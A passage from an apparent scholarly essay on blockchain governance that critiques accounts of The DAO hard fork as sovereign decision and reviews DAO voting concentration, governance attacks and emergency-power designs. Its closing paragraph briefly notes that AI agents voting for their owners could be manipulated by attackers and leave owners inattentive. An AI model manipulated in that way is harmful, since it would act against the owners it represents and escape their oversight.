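Reijers and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the core developers and the Ethereum Foundation acted as sovereign, even before the hard fork. Their evidence mostly concerns who controlled the process. Developers and Foundation members discussed the options behind closed doors, and prominent figures presented those options to the public, often without accounting for everyone's interests. The Foundation set the terms of the poll and the block at which it would count the votes, and the developers wrote the specification. Reijers and colleagues argue that this group recognised the emergency, revealed powers that the existing order had not given it, ended the emergency on its own timetable and shaped the order that followed.

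Wilcke wrote that neither the Foundation nor any other single entity could make the decision. But his post also set the wording of the choice, the deadline and the consequence of the vote. Whoever controls these has a lot of power, especially when the deadline is only a day or so away.

It is harder to show that this power amounted to sovereignty. In a footnote, Reijers and colleagues say that ether holders, developers, miners and exchanges all take part in governing Ethereum, and that it is not very clear which of them has decisive influence. They also suggest that future research examine the Foundation's role in declaring the exception and acting on it. Both remarks are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the developers and the Foundation were already sovereign.

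Although the fork depended on operators choosing to install it, Reijers and colleagues argue that the operators were only legitimising a decision that others had already made on their behalf. They compare the operators to Roman citizens after the Senate had declared a *tumultus*, an emergency such as an insurrection or foreign war. By taking up the defence of the Republic, the citizens gave democratic backing to the Senate's decision.

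The comparison fails because operators could have refused. If most of them had, the "decision" would have remained software that few people ran. They had a real veto, although ethpool's announcement shows how weak a veto can be when each person's best choice depends on what everyone else is doing. Operators could also only accept or reject the developers' terms, and nobody asked whether they would prefer an alternative, such as refunding only small investors.

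### Leaving instead of arguing

The dissenters did not have to accept the result. Reijers and colleagues discuss this using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving a failing organisation) and "voice" (staying and complaining). When exit is easy, people have less need of voice. Members of a blockchain community can leave, or start a new chain, far more easily than citizens can leave a state.

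Exit was unusually easy for ordinary ether holders in 2016. Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, confirmed that everyone who had held ether before the fork now owned coins on both chains, so they did not have to choose between them.

The split still caused problems. Both chains accepted the same transaction format, so someone could copy a payment from one chain and replay it on the other, spending coins that the owner had meant to keep. Buterin advised people who wanted to use their Ethereum Classic coins to move them to a separate account first. A month later, *Did Ethereum's Fork Validate Bitcoin Block Size Conservatism?* (Higgins, 2016) described the result as a chaotic transaction environment. The dissenters also lost the support of the Foundation, which committed its resources to the forked chain, and that chain kept the name Ethereum. Although the dissenters had technically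 stayed on the original chain, most of the institutions went with the majority to the forked one.

Reijers and colleagues expect exit to become harder. They argue that if a hard fork destroyed the wealth of everyone who opposed it, nobody could call the opponents' choice voluntary. They also imagine governments running basic services on blockchains, or refugee communities using them to manage identities and property rights. A fork can duplicate coins but not houses, so if two chains record different owners for the same house, the dispute moves off-chain, perhaps with threats or violence. They therefore want communities to rely less on exit and find easier and more meaningful ways for members to express their views.

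This answers the objection better for future systems than for Ethereum in 2016. The dissenters in 2016 kept their coins and their rules, and the attacker's ether stayed in place on their chain.

### Did the case test on-chain governance?

The hard fork did not test on-chain governance in the narrow sense, because Ethereum's code had no mechanism for voting on changes to its protocol. Two other episodes come closer to testing it.

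The DAO had a procedure for upgrading its code, but the token holders could not use it in time, although the flaw was public days before the attack. Once the money had gone, an upgrade could not have brought it back. This is evidence that amendment procedures written into code can be too slow, but it concerns an application running on a blockchain, not the blockchain's own protocol.

The soft-fork vote was a makeshift form of on-chain governance in the narrow sense. Miners would have recorded their votes in the blocks, and updated software would have automatically applied the result to both winners and losers. The plan ran into trouble when outsiders studied the code and found a security flaw in the proposal. A permanent voting system would have needed the same scrutiny. Neither episode shows what would have happened in Tezos.

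### The 2024 account

Six years later, three of the eight authors returned to the case in *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2024), a *George Washington Law Review* article. They contrast blockchains with internet platforms whose operators stand above the code. They state that no actor has a claim to sovereign authority over a blockchain network and even core developers cannot dictate changes alone. In their account, the attack led to a political decision that took effect through "a coordinated action of all network nodes". They add that the attack complied with the code but lacked legitimacy because it disregarded private property.

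The phrase "all network nodes" cannot be quite right, since they also report that some nodes rejected the change. More surprisingly, they say the case shows how people can violate the rule of code even without a sovereign. They cite the 2018 article for this, but that article argued that there was a sovereign, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

Part of the disagreement is about what "sovereign" means. In 2018 the sovereign was whoever decides on the exception, even if other people have to carry out the decision. In 2024 a sovereign is someone who stands above the code and can change it unilaterally. The core developers could fit the older definition but not the newer one. Needing other people's cooperation does not rule them out under the older definition, because a president who declares an emergency also needs police officers and soldiers to obey.

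The articles also cannot be reconciled by reading the 2018 article as an account of emergencies and the 2024 article as an account of normal operation, because the 2018 article finds a sovereign before the hard fork and the 2024 article denies that there was one during it.

The facts are easier to reconcile. Two days before the fork, Kar and Wong explained in the news outlet Quartz that core developers decide unilaterally to create a new version of the network, and that miners, exchanges and major applications then decide whether to join it. InterPARES Trust reproduces the passage. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reports that Christoph Jentzsch, who wrote The DAO's code, likewise credited developers, miners, exchanges and researchers together, though he had obvious reasons to be pleased with the outcome.

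So a small group could propose the fork, and everyone else could refuse it. The 2018 article describes the power to propose well but underrates the power to refuse. The 2024 article corrects this, but its phrase "coordinated action" obscures how few people did the coordinating. Neither power is sovereignty in Schmitt's sense, because the developers could not compel anyone to accept the fork and the operators could not set its terms.

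### One case

De Filippi and colleagues note in a footnote that scholars have discussed The DAO many times and that it remains one of the best examples of its kind, "if not the only one". However many articles discuss it, it is still a single case. It is enough to refute the idea that people cannot override coded rules, and it shows that a few well-placed people can organise an override in about five weeks. Reijers and colleagues want to conclude that on-chain governance is inherently vulnerable to such groups, but one case cannot establish this, because the claim also covers systems with different rules and different distributions of power.

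The circumstances were also unusual. Ethereum was less than a year old, its founder was active and widely trusted, and one contract held about a seventh of its currency. Most importantly, a waiting period kept the stolen ether in the child DAO while people argued. Wilcke warned in July that a protocol change would soon become impractical. If the attacker could have sold the ether on the first day, a hard fork would have had to take it from its buyers, and the community might well have decided to do nothing.

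## Evidence from other blockchain systems

Reijers and colleagues also give a general reason, beyond The DAO, to expect private groups to take control of blockchains. They call on-chain votes plutocratic because these votes usually count tokens or computing power, which favours the rich. This claim rests largely on a single working paper from 2017, when few DAOs existed. Researchers have since measured voting power in hundreds of DAOs.

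### How concentrated the votes are

*Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) brings together the main measurements of voting in DAOs. In the most recent, Cong and colleagues studied 342 DAOs and found that "blockvoters", defined as anyone with more than 5% of the votes on a proposal, held 76.2% of the voting power. Turnout averaged about 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary corporations. Barbereau and colleagues had earlier found that turnout fell over time, to between 1% and 2% in the latest votes they examined.

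Low turnout probably accounts for some of the concentration, because the 5% threshold for a blockvoter is a share of the votes cast on a proposal, not of all tokens. If 6.3% of tokens take part, someone who owns about 0.32% of all tokens counts as a blockvoter, mainly because most other holders didn't vote.

A second measurement is closer to what Reijers and colleagues fear. Kitzler and colleagues studied 872 DAOs to see how often contributors (owners, administrators, developers and other insiders) could decide votes by themselves. On average, contributors had enough voting power to do this in 7.54% of the DAOs (about 66). In the rest, they needed other people's votes, though perhaps not many, given such low turnout.

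So "plutocratic" seems a fair description, but that doesn't mean capture is likely. Shareholders also vote in proportion to what they own, and most companies survive. DAOs differ from companies in what happens when the majority behaves badly. In *How to Govern the Confidence Machine?*, De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2025) point out that company directors owe duties of loyalty and care, which a judge can apply to conduct that the company's bylaws never mention. Like Rodrigues, they see no such default rules for a DAO. This is a little overstated, since a court can still reach any participant it can identify, but many participants are pseudonymous.

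DAO votes are also easier to buy than political ones. Balietti and colleagues cite research that found trades large enough to swing a result, and examples of voters who held their tokens only while one proposal was open. A trader can also bet on a token's price falling and then vote for a harmful proposal.

Most of these figures describe DAOs that run on a blockchain, and they may not carry over to votes on a blockchain's own protocol. They also don't show that off-chain governance spreads power more widely. Balietti and colleagues cite a study which found that ten people wrote 68% of all formal proposals for changing Ethereum. Writing a proposal doesn't guarantee its adoption, but this finding suggests that small groups are common in both kinds of governance.

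### Who decided in other emergencies

Several later crises allow a more direct test.

| Crisis | Who decided | By what means | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steem, 2020 | A new owner and three exchanges | Coded election of block producers | About a week after the other side froze the owner's tokens |
| Build Finance, 2022 | One token holder | Coded vote | Days |
| Beanstalk, 2022 | One borrower | Coded emergency vote | About a day |
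| Compound, 2024 | One large holder, then a negotiation | Coded vote, then a bargain | Days |
| Ethereum after the Bybit theft, 2025 | Nobody overrode the ledger | None | No fork |
| Sui after the Cetus theft, 2025 | Validators, then a vote by stake | A block on certain accounts, then an upgrade | Hours, then about a week |
| Berachain after the Balancer theft, 2025 | Validators and the core team | A halt and a hard fork | Halted the same day |

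Steem provides the best evidence for Reijers and colleagues' argument. Token holders on this social media blockchain elected twenty main "witnesses" to produce blocks. Each holder could back up to thirty candidates at full weight, so whoever controlled a majority of the votes could fill every seat. In February 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought Steemit, the company behind the network, along with its large stock of tokens. The witnesses feared that Sun would vote with these tokens, so they installed a soft fork that froze them. On 2 March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex helped Sun replace the witnesses by voting with tokens that customers had deposited. The new witnesses lifted the freeze. Later that month the losing side copied the ledger to a new blockchain, Hive, but excluded the company's holdings.

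What happened on Steem is very close to private parties banding together and taking control, and they did it through a coded vote. But the old witnesses had acted first, by freezing tokens whose owner had not yet used them. Both sides claimed to be defending the network, and each had enough power to override the other for a while. Balietti and colleagues note that exchanges hold large amounts of DAO voting tokens but have never used them to vote. After Steem, it would be unwise to rely on exchanges continuing to abstain.

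Steem's election rule also made capture easier than it had to be, because an attacker with 51% of the votes could take all twenty seats and control the system completely. A Tezos amendment has to win two supermajority votes, so the same attacker could only block changes there.

At Build Finance, a small investment DAO, one person gathered enough tokens to pass, alone, a proposal that gave them control of its contracts. They then created more tokens and emptied the treasury, taking roughly half a million dollars. Schmitt's theory is not much help here, because there was no emergency beforehand and the attacker used the normal procedure without anyone suspending a rule.

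Compound, a lending service, had a similar problem in 2024. A large holder known as "Humpy" won a vote to send part of the reserves to a vault under Humpy's control. Many members called this an attack, although the vote was valid. The code had produced a clear result, but the two sides set it aside and negotiated a deal in which Humpy dropped the plan and the community agreed to develop a way of paying token holders.

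The thefts of 2025 are more like the attack on The DAO. In May someone stole about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Within hours Sui's validators refused to process transactions from the thief's accounts, which trapped around $160 million. About a week later a vote weighted by stake approved an upgrade that moved the trapped money without the thief's signature. Ethereum had needed five weeks to do much the same in 2016. In November someone stole more than $100 million from the trading service Balancer. Berachain's own exchange used similar code, so Berachain's validators halted their whole blockchain and restarted it with a hard fork.

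Ethereum, by contrast, did not fork after hackers took about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, a theft the FBI blamed on North Korea. Some people called for a reversal, but Ethereum developers explained that it was impractical because the thieves could move the ether immediately and any rollback would also undo uninvolved people's payments. The stolen ether was worth more than twenty times what the attacker took from The DAO in dollars, but it was only about a third of one percent of all ether, and no waiting period held it in place.

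I would not call that an absence of sovereignty in Schmitt's sense, since deciding that there is no exception is also a decision.

 

But the ledger would have stood even if nobody had decided anything, whereas an override needs many people to act together, which is much harder on some chains than others. Sui has a little over a hundred validators, who can agree in an afternoon. Ethereum has far more, running several different versions of the software. The weakness Reijers and colleagues describe is therefore common, but its size depends on how many people must cooperate and whether the money is still within reach. It is also not specific to coded voting, because the quickest overrides, on Sui and Berachain, began with validators coordinating off-chain.

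### Rule of code and rule by code

In their 2024 article, De Filippi and colleagues offer a distinction for sorting these cases. The rule *of* law binds everyone, including the government. Under rule *by* law, a ruler uses the law to control other people but remains above it. They apply the same distinction to software. A social media company rules by code, because it can change a setting and ban a user, whereas a public blockchain has the rule of code.

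They argue that the rule of code meets many of the formal requirements of the rule of law, because its rules are public, fairly stable, and the same for all, but that it does nothing to ensure that the rules are just.

The line between the two conditions is also harder to draw than Reijers and co-authors imply. They acknowledge that a few people with shared keys can often upgrade a DAO's contracts, but reply that these people must still follow the procedure in the code. But if that procedure lets any three of five keyholders change anything they like, those three can in practice override code that formally binds everyone equally. It would be more accurate to treat the two conditions as ends of a scale.

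Tornado Cash is near the rule-of-code end. It is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides where money comes from. Users pay into a pool from one account and withdraw to another, so observers cannot easily connect the two. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury forbade Americans to deal with it, alleging that it had helped North Korean hackers launder stolen money. The project's code disappeared from the hosting site GitHub, its DAO shut down, and the authorities arrested one developer and later charged two founders. The contracts kept running, and users deposited more than $1.9 billion in the first half of 2024.

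On 26 November 2024, a US appeals court ruled against the sanctions, holding that smart contracts nobody can change are not "property" under the sanctions law, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. According to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), the court reasoned that property is something a person can own and control, and not even the developers could control these contracts. A lower court had compared the contracts to vending machines, which, unlike the contracts, have owners.

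The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) confirms that the department took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. According to WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025), the Treasury described the removal as discretionary and cited "novel legal and policy issues". Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* notes that the court ruling covered only unchangeable contracts and left open whether the Treasury could sanction Tornado Cash as an organisation.

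Legal action affected the people behind Tornado Cash more than it affected the code. A Dutch court sentenced the developer Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted a founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges. The other founder charged in the US, Roman Semenov, stayed on the sanctions list when Tornado Cash came off it, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

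The Tornado Cash contracts did run themselves, but on Ethereum, whose operators had shown in 2016 that they could override a contract if enough of them agreed. They could have disabled Tornado Cash in the same way, and the contracts kept running because nobody organised enough people to do so.

### Emergency powers fixed in advance

If people will override code in emergencies, a community could at least decide beforehand who may do it. Reijers and colleagues suggest studying "constitutional dictatorship", a term from the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter. Rossiter argued in a 1948 book that a democracy can grant extraordinary powers in a crisis and still recover, if it sets strict conditions. For example, the people who receive the powers should not decide that an emergency exists, and the grant should specify how the powers will end.

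Code suits the second condition well. A contract can cancel an emergency power at a fixed block, and officials cannot extend it at their discretion. The first condition is harder to put into code, because someone still has to judge whether the situation is an emergency.

Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has tried a similar approach. Its token holders elect a Security Council of twelve, nine of whom can change the code immediately in an emergency but must explain their actions afterwards. This is much better than a private chat channel, since everyone knows in advance who holds the power and how many must agree. But the council both declares the emergency and acts on it, which Rossiter warned against.

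The Beanstalk DAO's code included an emergency power that let a two-thirds majority pass a proposal after only one day, so that members could respond quickly to a crisis. In April 2022 an attacker used it to steal $182 million, by Balietti and colleagues' estimate. The attacker submitted a proposal to hand over the DAO's money, waited a day, and borrowed about a billion dollars in cryptocurrency for the length of a single transaction. The loan gave the attacker enough votes to pass the proposal, and the attacker repaid it in the same transaction. Counting only tokens that voters had held since before the proposal would have stopped the theft, but the episode is a warning that attackers can also use any shortcut meant for defenders.

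De Filippi and colleagues collect other remedies in their 2025 introduction to a journal issue on trust in blockchains. Some are technical, such as code audits, rewards for reporting bugs, and contracts that someone can pause. Others bring back human judgment. Eric Alston, for instance, suggests an appeal process for events that the code did not anticipate, while Shawn Bayern proposes that blockchain organisations voluntarily submit to company law and so benefit from centuries of legal experience with unexpected disputes.

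Allen, Berg and Lane, in the same issue, describe a trade-off between "insider costs" (the people in charge may steal) and "outsider costs" (strangers may take over). Uniswap, a large exchange, keeps its treasury in a wallet that needs several signatures. This protects the money from a hostile buyer of tokens, but members have to trust the signatories. SushiSwap, a rival, was harmed by an insider when its anonymous founder abused sole control of the treasury. It then moved the keys to a small group.

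A power to pause is safer than a power to move money, because a thief who steals a pause key can cause a nuisance but cannot profit directly. A pause also gives people time to argue, as The DAO's waiting period did in 2016. It would not have helped at Build Finance, where the attacker won control of the contracts themselves. Insiders could also misuse a pause to trap people's savings.

A pause button also creates a legal risk, because a regulator or court can order whoever controls it to press it. The appeals court protected Tornado Cash's contracts because nobody could change them. In a related English case, Craig Wright's company, Tulip Trading, claimed that thieves had taken bitcoin worth about £3 billion and that Bitcoin's developers had a duty to write software to recover it. The High Court rejected the idea that owners entrust their property to a shifting, unidentified group of developers,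 but the Court of Appeal thought such a duty was possible. If courts did impose one, a judge might have the final decision in an emergency, which neither the developers nor their critics intended.

The 2018 article does not discuss AI, but De Filippi, one of its co-authors, has since taken up the subject. In their talk *When operational autonomy of blockchains meets decisional autonomy of AI*, De Filippi and Fannizadeh (2025) distinguish the "operational autonomy" of smart contracts, which run without an operator, from the "decisional autonomy" of AI. They consider what happens when the two are combined, for example in a DAO that an AI system governs. Balietti and colleagues expect that AI agents could solve the problem of low turnout by voting on their owners' behalf, but warn that attackers could manipulate the agents and that owners might stop paying attention. An agent could also respond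 to situations that no programmer had anticipated. That would remove one reason to need a human in an emergency, but a community would still have to decide who may overrule the agent when it makes a mistake.
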